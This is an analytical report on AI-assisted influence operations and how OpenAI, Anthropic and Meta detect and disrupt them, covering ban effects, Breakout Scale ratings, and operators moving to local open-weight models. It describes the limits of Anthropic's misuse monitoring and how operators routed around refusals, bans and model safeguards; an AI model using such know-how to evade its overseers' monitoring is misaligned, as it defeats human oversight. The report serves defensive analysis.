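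OpenAI's original rating was too high because the company took a notice on a school's website as evidence of something the school had done. An estimate of reach can also be too low if it counts only reactions to the original post. The October 2024 report describes a hoax in which someone, probably in the United States, forged an error message to make an X account look like a Russian bot whose ChatGPT credit had run out. The original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, but other people's posts about it spread at least a thousand times as far. OpenAI placed the hoax near the top of Category Three, above Stop News.

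Raw numbers can also overstate engagement. Doppelganger's posts on X in 2024 typically had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. Real readers don't behave like that, and OpenAI inferred that the operation was faking the shares.

Outsiders were able to correct the Stop News rating because the partners' websites were public. A rating that was too low would be harder to correct, since outsiders would first have to find posts or readers that OpenAI had missed. The correction took a year. When OpenAI dropped the threshold in April 2025, its published record still overstated the reach of Stop News, so this error can't have made the danger look smaller than it was.

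### What the ban achieved

OpenAI judged that the 2025 activity was an attempt to continue the earlier operation after the bans by OpenAI and other companies. The operators used the same fake outlets in Africa and Britain and again wrote advertising for Russian businesses on the side, this time including unlicensed gambling. OpenAI did not say when they returned to ChatGPT, but their TikTok newsreader was praising Russia by January 2025, three months after the first report. VIGINUM thought the websites had been inactive since December, so an investigator who watched only the sites could have concluded that the disruption had worked.

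The operators began generating far fewer images, a decline that VIGINUM dated to the publication of the Meta and OpenAI reports. Exposure may have caused the decline, but the operators had also moved on to video, for which they needed ChatGPT only in part. They would paste in a long Russian text, ask for a video script and have the model translate it into French. For the most elaborate videos, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt for another company's video generator. OpenAI could ban the accounts used to write the scripts, but it could not cut off access to the video generator and was unable to confirm which one the operators had used.

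They seem to have had nobody who knew French well. One caption contained a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, which suggests that someone had transcribed the soundtrack without checking the transcript. Losing ChatGPT would therefore have hindered them, at least until they found another translator. Many other models can translate Russian into French.

Franklin and colleagues had expected this kind of persistence. Earlier Russian operations tended to change tactics after a removal, and some shut down after repeated ones. Since 2022, contractors had instead kept creating new accounts with little effort to build an audience. Franklin and colleagues predicted that website-based operations would continue for as long as customers paid for them, whether or not they had any effect, unless others disrupted the internet infrastructure behind them. If so, neither a ban nor a tiny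 audience gives such a contractor much reason to stop.

Bans seem to disrupt an operation more when it depends on AI at every stage. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off A2Z, a network that mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan and also commented on European politics. A2Z had used OpenAI's models to write biographies for its fake personas, analyze other people's posts, and draft and proofread replies in many languages. This allowed it to run about 150 known accounts on X and Facebook, a job OpenAI thought would once have required a large team. After the ban, the known accounts went silent at once and stayed silent through the elections in the European Union, Britain and France. The ban probably prevented little persuasion, since the largest following OpenAI found among the network's X accounts was 222.

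Some of them started posting again in late August. A few of the new posts looked AI-generated, but the text had not come from OpenAI's models. The ban had disrupted the operation for nearly three months, at a time of year when a delay that long mattered, before it shifted to other tools. OpenAI later recognized A2Z as the actor behind the operation in Anthropic's 2025 report.

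## Anthropic's reports: operations seen while they are being built

OpenAI banned A2Z and Stop News after both networks had begun posting. In principle, an AI developer could act earlier, because operators often use a model to plan a campaign, choose its targets and write its material before anyone outside can see the result. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that social media companies usually see an operation once its content is circulating, but Anthropic may see it on its Claude models "while the operation is still being built" and can often stop it before it launches. If so, disruption could prevent harm instead of cutting it short. One of Anthropic's published cases closely fits this account, but most of the others don't.

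### The influence-for-hire service of 2025

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) appeared on April 23, eight days after OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold. Its most novel case was a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. OpenAI later traced this operation to A2Z.

The Hacker News (2025) lists at least four campaigns. Their accounts praised the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticized European regulation. They also promoted politicians and development projects in Kenya, supported Albanian figures, and talked to Iranians about cultural identity. Anthropic thought the themes resembled those of state campaigns but could not confirm that any state was behind them.

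Earlier operators had used models mainly to write, but this one also had Claude decide what each account should do. The operator's software kept a structured file on every persona's political views and past activity, and Claude chose whether that persona should comment on a real user's post, like it, share it or ignore it. A persona that supported development projects in Kenya might, for example, have liked a post about a new road and ignored one about football. When Claude chose to comment, it wrote the reply in the persona's voice and language. The accounts had instructions to answer with humor or sarcasm if real users accused them of being bots.

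The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their posts went viral. Neither fact is much evidence of how persuasive the accounts were. Liking a stranger's post counts as engagement, and Anthropic did not say how many people responded. The lack of viral posts is not very reassuring, because the operator was aiming for long-term contact and moderate opinions, not large audiences.

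The case is weak evidence for early detection, because the accounts were already interacting with real people in several languages when Anthropic banned the operator, and Anthropic gave neither a start date nor a ban date. But it suggests that a developer sees more of an operation when the operator hands over more of the work. Someone who only asks for a translation reveals one text, while this operator's decisions about likes and replies went through Claude, which must have left Anthropic with something close to a log of the campaign.

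### How Anthropic looks for misuse

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, versions of Claude that check conversations for particular kinds of violations in real time. If a classifier flags a user as possibly producing spam, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a few kinds of cases it can block the answer.

Classifiers have trouble with requests that are harmful only in combination. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and a single click looks the same in both cases.

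In their method, a model first reduces each exchange to a short note on what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these notes together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical exchanges. If human reviewers agree that the report points to a violation, they check the exchanges it refers to and a random sample of others before anyone bans the user. For exchanges in which people used Claude to control a computer, Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the notes accurate enough for this purpose and 98% complete enough. These figures don't measure the share of abusers that the method catches.

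*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that searches across users instead. A model notes the topic of each conversation, software groups conversations with similar topics, and a model then titles and describes each group. In one group, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. The same approach should expose a hundred fake citizens who all complain about one politician. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations. Anthropic used it in the months before the 2024 US elections, and most of the election-related activity the company removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules forbid.

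Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge several limits of Clio. It finds patterns that recur across many conversations, so it is of little use for catching a rare but serious case. It can miss a plan that someone divides among several companies' models. Anthropic excludes some trusted customers from the analysis because it has agreed not to retain their data. A search that finds no misuse also does not prove that none occurred.

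Human investigators cover part of this gap by looking into unusual spikes in an account's activity, comparing Anthropic's data with outside reports, and watching forums and messaging services where operators may be active. Anthropic credits a combination of classifiers, summaries and Clio with finding the 2025 case, but doesn't say which of them detected it first.

Testing before release can improve this monitoring. When Anthropic tested Claude's computer-use tool before launch, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts in advance. Investigators could similarly use a persuasion test to learn which new abilities to watch for, so a company that replaces the test with monitoring may weaken that monitoring.

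### Nine operations in the 2026 report

Anthropic published its next detailed account of influence operations on September 10, 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The account covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Target | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What Claude helped to produce | How Anthropic found it | Breakout category |
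|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian speaker working for Politology, an influence organization under Russian foreign intelligence | Radio scripts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Outside tip | Four |
| Audiences on six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Continuing investigations in the region | Two |
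| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul | A platform that ran about 1,000 fake X accounts | Internal detection | Two |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global audience | Four people producing content for Russian state media | Articles, captions and voiceover scripts | Internal detection | None given |
| Iran and foreign audiences | Three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals and personas | Internal investigation | Three |
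| Rural Bangladesh | One supporter of the Awami League, a party now out of power | At least 300 invented news stories | Internal investigation | Three |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to the MEK, an exiled opposition group | Messages in the name of a real activist | Internal investigation | Two |
| Kenya | One person, plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition | Batches of 50 tweets | Tip from OpenAI | One |
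| The Muslim Brotherhood, and UN experts who had criticized the UAE | One person linked to UAE government officials | Reports for a fake NGO, testimony for the UN | Internal investigation | Three |

These nine operations are not a representative sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. It did not say how many influence operations it had disrupted in total. In an earlier account of its election work, Anthropic counted about 100 enforcement actions in a year, including warnings and bans. Without a similar total for 2026, outsiders can't tell whether the nine are most of what it found or a small part.

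The ratings are also hard to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond those channels' own audiences. It rated the UAE operation a Three because it was active on several platforms. OpenAI had lowered Stop News to a Two because it lacked evidence that the operation had spread between communities, and by that standard both of the operations Anthropic rated might be Twos.

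A category can also understate the danger. The MEK-linked operators had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware of this. The operators also analyzed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its public content circulated through the group's own media. A model developer's view is especially valuable in this case because outside researchers could hardly have found the private conversations.

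All nine operations used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found none that used Fable, its most capable public model, or Mythos, which the general public can't use. Fable's safeguards may have deterred operators, operators may not have needed it, or investigators may have missed its use. The report therefore describes no experience of policing influence operations that use Anthropic's strongest models, which a persuasion threshold would be most likely to hold back.

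### What Anthropic means by uplift

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks for differences in speed, scale and depth. It introduces the term for cyberattacks, where it can give figures such as the hours between a break-in and the theft of data. For example, an attacker gains speed if an attack that used to take a week now takes a day, and gains scale by attacking thirty targets instead of three.

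Anthropic describes the uplift to influence operations mostly as labor saved. It says the Iranian institutions produced plans and manuals that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office, and that individual employees of Russian state media produced far more than they could have without Claude. These judgments are plausible, but Anthropic does not compare the operators' output before and after they began using Claude. In the Kenyan case, the operator had decided on the political messages before using Claude, which mainly added volume and the appearance of authenticity.

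This measure can't replace a persuasion test, because it doesn't show whether Claude's text changes more minds than the operators' own. An operator could write fifty times as many tweets with Claude and still persuade no one. A more persuasive model would make each tweet more damaging, but might not change the number of tweets.

### How early the bans came

Anthropic gives no ban date for any of the nine operations. But it disrupted them all between December 2025 and August 2026, so readers can set limits on the timing where it dates some of the activity.

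| Operation | Earliest dated activity | What the dates imply about the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Russian state media in Moldova | Before the election of September 28, 2025 | At least two months after the vote |
| LKM's fake news sites | Domains and most X accounts created in mid-2025; coordinated articles on September 11 | More than eleven weeks after those articles |
| Malaysia | News site's domain registered on May 10, 2026 | Less than four months after the registration |
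| UAE | Coordinated X campaign on June 4, 2026 | Less than three months after that campaign, if it came later |

A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news into articles for Russian media and to spread invented, defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu before Moldova's parliamentary election. The best match Anthropic found for the editor's output was a Telegram post with about 2,000 views, which probably had little effect. But the ban came in December, after the election, so it could not have prevented any effect the claims had on the result.

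Anthropic says that it disrupted the LKM network early, before it could build an authentic audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenters had been promoting them on X, so "early" means only that the operation had not yet succeeded. It isn't clear that the ban is what kept it from finding an audience. Stop News carried on for a year after it was first exposed and still found few people willing to share its content.

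The Malaysian case supports Anthropic's argument better. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and Anthropic banned its operator before the next general election. But the fake accounts were already running. The operator's dashboard showed engagement in the millions for one senior official, which Anthropic could not verify, and somebody had requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account.

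A ban also leaves operators with what the model has already made for them. The Malaysian platform's operator had used Claude to write software, which keeps working after the account closes. The Bangladeshi operator wrote a script to queue videos on YouTube at least a month ahead, so videos could keep appearing after a Claude ban unless YouTube removed them. That operator had also rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects the operator to try to return.

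After Anthropic published its report, politicians in Malaysia called for a joint investigation and the communications regulator sought clarification, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). The platform's operator had pursued a contract with that regulator, apparently without success. More than two months after the report, Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026) reported that Malaysia's government had asked Anthropic for information about the operation.

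The UAE case is harder to classify because Anthropic describes the outcome in two ways. In its overview of trends, it lists ghost-written testimony that speakers delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council. In the case study, it says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. If speakers did read it to the Council, the operation had achieved one of its aims before Anthropic stopped it.

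The best example of an operation that Anthropic caught during construction is a case it reported under surveillance, separately from the nine influence cases. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor. The user was building a system to sort people in Iran and the Gulf by location and politics, and had also prepared more than 255 fake social media identities. The work was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the identities. In all nine influence cases, at least some content had already appeared in public.

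### Operations that others found first

Anthropic says it found seven of the nine cases through its own detection or investigations. Outside tips led it to the other two, which have the highest and lowest ratings of the nine.

Anthropic learned of the highest-rated operation, in the Central African Republic, from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence networks. Its article *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes invoices from April and May 2026 for ordinary subscriptions to the two services, at a little over €20 a month each. The invoices led to Politology's coordinator in the country. The investigators gave the information to both companies. OpenAI traced and suspended a group of accounts that had mainly translated and summarized press reviews. Anthropic was still investigating when the article appeared on July 7.

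Translation and summarizing are typical gray-zone requests, which may explain how the ChatGPT accounts escaped notice, but the operator's requests to Claude went much further. They included anti-French talking points in news stories, forged gendarmerie and defense ministry documents, and a system for scoring radio staff partly on their politics. When Claude refused to name real people as militants for security forces to act against, the operator switched to anonymous sources. Apparently none of this had led Anthropic to the account before the tip arrived.

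The operation was also already established. *Manufacturing enemies* (All Eyes on Wagner, 2026) reports that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, created and funded its main outlet, Radio Lengo Songo, in 2017. In May 2024 the station announced the arrest of an "American spy" who was in fact a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American NGO. The station already had an audience, which accounts for much of the Category Four rating, and banning the operators from Claude could stop them from using it to write but could not take the station off the air.

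In the lowest-rated operation, in Kenya, OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic's own investigation then found the person mass-producing tweets with Claude. The operator used the same template to advertise retail brands, so many of the requests would have looked like ordinary marketing. The ban came well before the 2027 general election that some of the tweets anticipated.

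CopyCop is a Russian network with more than 300 fake news sites, over four times as many as LKM. According to OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), its operators ran versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own machines. No developer could therefore have acted on a similar tip about CopyCop.

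## The Chinese police-linked account and the move to other models

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized human rights conditions in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead anyway. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement and published the case in February 2026, when Takaichi was prime minister. In *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*, Savov quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, who said she saw no basis for the accusation.

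### The campaign against Takaichi

The user's draft plan had six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would use fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents to send Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration. They would also stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, turn attention from China to American tariffs, and spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia. The progress report covered every part except the comments about Inner Mongolia.

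The refusal worked as OpenAI intended because the user was open about the purpose. But the user already had a plan, and ChatGPT withheld only advice on improving it.

It isn't certain what the operators used instead of ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that they probably relied on Chinese models running on their own machines. OpenAI's written account concludes only that the campaign seems to have proceeded without ChatGPT, so people may have done some of the work by hand. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, posted five anti-Takaichi cartoons on October 27, four of which were labeled as AI-made. OpenAI does not think its own models produced them.

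OpenAI could trace the campaign because the progress report included a rare hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found a small number of uses on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, starting in late October. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by two weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since outsiders don't know when it was due to start. In November the accounts switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag. If the clumsy first version came from a weaker translation tool, the refusal made the operators' Japanese less polished for a few weeks.

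Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. No video on its YouTube channel had more than four views by November 28, its most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and its posts on X typically drew no reaction. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so these counts may miss some of the audience. OpenAI did not rate the campaign on the Breakout Scale, but the visible evidence would place it in Category Two. The platforms' removals probably hurt the campaign more than the refusal did.

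### What the status reports disclosed

The user regularly had ChatGPT edit status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. According to one draft, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and other drafts mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams had thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and worked on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms. The user listed over 100 tactics, from flooding conversations with irrelevant posts to targeting a dissident's mental health.

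CyberScoop's *Chinese group's ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out that all of this comes from one account. In the documents, officials may also have been boasting to their superiors. OpenAI looked for public evidence of the claims.

| Target | What the user claimed | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| Jie Lijian, a dissident | Operators invented his death and mass-posted an obituary and photos of a gravestone | An X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that posted an obituary in August 2023, when similar posts were spreading in China |
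| Hui Bo, a critic on X | They provoked him into arguments, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of lookalike accounts | X had restricted his account by November 2025, and lookalikes filled the search results; OpenAI could not confirm the complaints |
| Dissidents who might join Bluesky | They created accounts in the dissidents' names first | Five accounts in Hui's name, all created on December 5, 2024 |
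| More than 20 dissidents | They ran a website that published personal information | A site with the same unusual title, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024 |
| An unnamed critic, apparently in the United States | Operators posed as US immigration officials and warned that the critic's statements were illegal | No public trace that could confirm it |

The matches make it likely that the user had real knowledge of these operations, but they don't confirm the size of the staff. A matching obituary doesn't prove that the police posted it, and OpenAI did not attribute that account to any particular operation.

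The user's engagement figures are easier to believe because they are unflattering. One unit counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments, and the operation's own accounts may have supplied some of that engagement.

The operation could have harmed the people the police were trying to silence even though its posts drew little engagement. The user described plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then photographing the posters and circulating the photos online. The user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify this, and Hui and two other targets it checked still had active accounts at the end of November. A persuasion test would not have measured this danger, because frightening people does not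 require skill at changing their opinions.

OpenAI learned all this from someone who used ChatGPT mostly for editing. It matched online posts to the operations, but the posts did not appear to come from its models. If the user had also edited the reports with a local model, OpenAI would have seen nothing, so the case is weak evidence that a developer sees the operations that matter. Once OpenAI banned the account, it could no longer learn about the operations from it.

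### What a refusal or a ban costs an operator

When operators can move to another model, the value of a ban is only the difference between the model they lose and the best one they can still use, plus the trouble of switching. Suppose a team produces 1,000 usable comments a day with ChatGPT, 900 with an open-weight model and 200 by hand. If the team already has the open-weight model running, it loses 100 comments a day after a ban. If it first needs three weeks to buy and set up a computer, it has to write by hand in the meantime and loses 800 comments a day, or 16,800 over the three weeks, which could matter a great deal just before a vote.

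The Chinese teams seem to have already done the work needed to switch to other models. According to the user's reports, they used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal paperwork, mostly by running open-weight models on their own computers. One monthly report listed DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, but it had already exposed other users in China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media. The user still kept returning to ChatGPT, which suggests it was better or more convenient for some tasks.

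Where an operator goes also matters. When A2Z moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, Anthropic caught it. But a ban can push better-equipped operators to local models, where no developer can see what they do.

Bans don't seem to permanently deter operators from using hosted services. The police-linked user's reports mentioned a website that OpenAI had exposed in May 2024, when it banned Spamouflage's accounts. Seventeen months later, someone with inside knowledge of the site was sharing that knowledge with ChatGPT. A later Chinese group, described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident whom the police-linked user had also named as a target. The models refused to write personal attacks on him.

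### CopyCop before and after its own server

Displacement is easier to follow with CopyCop, the Russian network of fake news sites also known as Storm-1516. Researchers recorded its output when it first adopted a commercial model, and leaked documents describe how it replaced Western AI services.

One of its early sites, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied articles from partisan and Russian state media almost word for word, and then it began rewriting them with OpenAI's GPT-3. This became known because one article included a line saying so. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared 22,889 articles from before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier peak and covered a wider range of subjects, and the new articles were as persuasive as the old ones in a survey experiment. Wack and colleagues acknowledge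 that the site may have changed in other ways at the same time, but their study makes a before-and-after comparison, which Anthropic's estimates of uplift lack.

According to documents that a European intelligence service shared with The Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal), the network's sites began to have trouble accessing Western AI systems in the spring of 2024. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff living in Moscow, asked for money to build a server that would generate the content without Western technology. An officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, helped pay for it, and it was running by the summer. Dougan denied any connection with the GRU and called the documents fabricated.

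The American government later gave a similar account. US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* describes a server that a Moscow institute built with GRU funding. The funding also helped pay the rent for the apartment where the server was kept. The server's stated purpose was to avoid foreign web hosts that would block the operation. Pressure from hosting companies may therefore have contributed to the move as much as lost access to AI did. Neither account identifies an AI developer that had banned Dougan.

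McKenzie Sadeghi, a researcher at the disinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, told the Post that the new server had led to an explosion of output. She also said the network's audience had grown from 37.7 million views in May to 64 million by October, but the October figure counts all views since September 2023. If the May figure is a running total too, the network was gaining somewhat under 5 million views a month before May and a little over 5 million afterward. That is a small increase for the months before a presidential election. The figures show that losing Western AI had not reduced the audience by October, but not that the server enlarged it.

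Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that the operators were probably running a small Llama 3 model on their own machines, one that other people had modified so that it rarely refuses. Dougan had spoken in Moscow of using an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama and of asking the state news agency TASS for articles to train it on. A French television interview showed him with software for running models locally. An article on one fake American site also included a stray reply in which the model gave January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff.

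Recorded Future thinks such modifications make a model less reliable at following instructions, which would be a disadvantage of leaving commercial services. The stray replies are consistent with that. But DC Weekly had published parts of its instructions to the model when it was using GPT-3, so the operators' carelessness may explain the errors just as well.

A small model is good enough because most of the text it writes is padding. Of the 35 American-themed sites that the network registered in January 2025, only six had carried its fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media by that September. The others republished rewritten news, which makes a fake outlet look established. People prepare the stories meant to spread, often with a forged document or a faked video, and sympathetic influencers pass them on. According to Recorded Future, the results routinely reach Categories Three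 and Four of the Breakout Scale, well above most operations in OpenAI's early reports.

The network has also lasted. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (July 2026) ranks it among the most active Russian operations. Leaving commercial AI seems to have meant a few difficult months and the cost of a server, which a state agency was willing to pay.

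### Olejnik's experiment with small models

An operator without a state sponsor may not need a special server. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether small models on ordinary consumer hardware could write consistently in the voices of invented political commentators. He used three open-weight models and one that Google builds into its Chrome browser.

He gave each model eight personas, such as a sarcastic far-right commentator and an empathetic moderate. The models answered 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In one version, the persona replied to the original post, and in the other it argued with the comment that the original poster had found most convincing. This produced 11,520 replies. Another run of one of the models then scored how well each reply fitted its persona.

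None of the replies was a refusal. The median score for matching the persona's style, tone and politics was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and the choice of persona affected the results far more than the choice of model did. The extreme personas' replies were more often strongly ideological when they answered a counterargument (69% to 85%, depending on the model) than when they answered an original post (42% to 64%). The models were poor at keeping to the requested length.

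Olejnik measured consistency but not persuasion, which is a much higher standard. No person read the replies for the study, and the model that scored them had also written some of them. All the replies were short and in English, and he posted none of them online. The experiment shows that a cheap system can stay in character without supervision, but it did not test whether readers would believe the replies or even notice them.

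Olejnik cites stronger evidence on persuasion from Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who gave a small Llama model extra training for political conversation. The trained model matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o in several settings, although more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. An operator with the skill to do this could get a persuasive model without relying on a hosted service, and the developer of the original model would not know.

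Olejnik argues that covert operators can't safely depend on another company's service because doing so may expose them, but many do it anyway. The police-linked user gave an American company drafts of internal reports. All Eyes on Wagner found that Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic had put one ChatGPT invoice in the name of a French embassy employee whom Politology's outlets were smearing. Developers will keep catching people like this, but more careful operators are more likely to use local models, so disruption reports probably overrepresent careless operators.

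He concludes that governments should rely less on restricting access to models and more on detecting coordinated behavior in online conversations and shutting down the account farms behind it. His argument supports disruption by social media platforms and hosting companies, but it gives little support to a plan that depends on what an AI developer can see of its own users.

### What a release threshold could add

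A persuasion threshold at OpenAI would not have stopped these operators either, because it would not have applied to the developers of Qwen, DeepSeek or Llama. It would also have allowed GPT-3, whose articles for DC Weekly were about as persuasive as the human-written ones they replaced. That is roughly the medium level, which OpenAI's 2023 framework permitted. Withholding a model, like banning an account, hinders an operator only to the extent that the model is better than the best available alternative.

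The difference could be large for a model well ahead of the rest, which is the kind thresholds are meant to catch. Suppose a new model persuaded twice as many people as any open-weight model, and open-weight developers needed nine months to catch up. If its developer released it and relied on bans, every operator the developer failed to detect would have the better model for those nine months. Delaying the release would keep it from those operators and give platforms time to prepare, and an election might pass before the release. It may also slow imitators, who can train their own models on a released model's answers.

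How long such a delay would last is a guess. It could be only a few weeks if a rival company released something similar.

The case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models, because their developers have no accounts to ban afterward. They also can't rely on built-in refusals, as CopyCop's modified Llama illustrates, or recall downloaded copies. A useful test would have to include versions trained further for persuasion, since the small Llama model matched GPT-4o only after such training. After release, developers have to look for misuse elsewhere. Meta, for example, can see the accounts that share CopyCop's stories on Facebook, though not what its operators ask Llama to write.

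## Meta's reports: operations seen from the social platforms

Unlike an AI developer, a social media company cannot see the prompts behind an influence operation, but it can count the accounts that post the results, the accounts that follow them and the money the operators spend on advertising. After OpenAI shared its findings on the International Burke Institute, the fake think tank it had traced to Russia, Meta removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. In Meta's August 2026 threat report, Franklin and colleagues counted about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram, after the operators had spent about $6,400 on ads. Nobody could have worked out from the prompts that the operators had spent about $16 per follower.

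### What a platform can count

Meta publishes similar figures for the other networks it removes. The table gives seven examples from its reports of December 2025, March 2026 and August 2026.

| Network | Page followers | Instagram followers | Ad spending | Use of AI that Meta described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African freelancers, probably working for people in Russia (December 2025) | 621,400 | None given | $107,300 | None |
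| Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator (March 2026) | 238,000 | 36,000 | $49,000 | None |
| Network in France and Spain, probably working for Russians (August 2026) | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 | Nothing specific |
| Pakistani military's public relations wing (March 2026) | 64,000 | 5,000 | $3,000 | Finding targets, writing in several languages, video "journalists" |
| Israeli influence-for-hire operation (August 2026) | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 | Automated comments |
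| Burke Institute (August 2026) | 200 | 200 | $6,400 | Faces, videos, biographies, research articles |
| Iranian network aimed at Americans (March 2026) | 15 | 41,000 | None | Profile pictures |

The three networks with the most Page followers also spent the most on ads, and Meta didn't single out any use of AI in them. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and Meta may have left out some uses of AI. But the pattern fits OpenAI's observation that an operation's audience depends mainly on how it distributes its posts.

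The largest of these networks relied on hired people. In December 2025, Franklin and colleagues described social media managers in Mali, Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries who ran Pages that posed as local news outlets. Some advertised their services on the freelance site Upwork, and most of them probably did not know that their clients were working for Russia. Their ads attacked African partnerships with France and the United States, and used spellings such as "fr@nce" to get past Meta's filters. At an illustrative price of $2 per thousand showings, $107,300 would buy more than 50 million showings of an ad. The 50 Stop News videos that OpenAI counted on YouTube had about 255,000 views in total.

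Follower counts can also mislead, because they include fake accounts. The Iranian network had about 41,000 followers on Instagram, but Franklin and colleagues found that it attracted negligible engagement from real communities. The Israeli operation used clusters of automated accounts to comment on its main accounts' posts, a method its operators called "Mother-Child". Meta estimated in its *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing under the EU's disinformation code, that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the last quarter of 2025.

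Meta can probably tell how many of a network's followers are real, since it constantly looks for fake accounts. It must also have a good idea of how many people saw each post. But its case studies give neither figure, and they don't rate operations on the Breakout Scale. Outsiders therefore know how much the Ruposters operators spent, but not how many people watched their videos.

### Removing a network and watching for its return

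Meta tries to remove all of a network's assets together, including any ads still running, because any accounts it missed could keep operating and rebuild the network. Investigators connect the accounts through shared behavior and technical traces. For example, they linked the African freelancers partly because separate Pages ran nearly identical ads, with the same misspellings, within two days of each other.

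When Meta removes an operator's Pages, the operator loses the audience it has built there and has to start again. A ban by an AI developer does less damage because it leaves the Pages and followers in place.

Many operators start again after a removal. After Meta removed the Iranian network, its operators soon returned to Instagram but no longer built elaborate characters, such as an American political scientist with a doctorate. They created accounts quickly and mostly posted comments. Meta removed these accounts too, some automatically and the rest by hand. In the first removal, the operators had lost work that was slow to replace, even with AI-generated faces.

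The African operation recovered more easily. When Meta removed a freelancer's accounts, the clients could hire another freelancer with an established profile and local knowledge. Some freelancers also returned, using fake accounts to create similar Pages. Franklin and colleagues reported that such campaigns could continue with little interruption.

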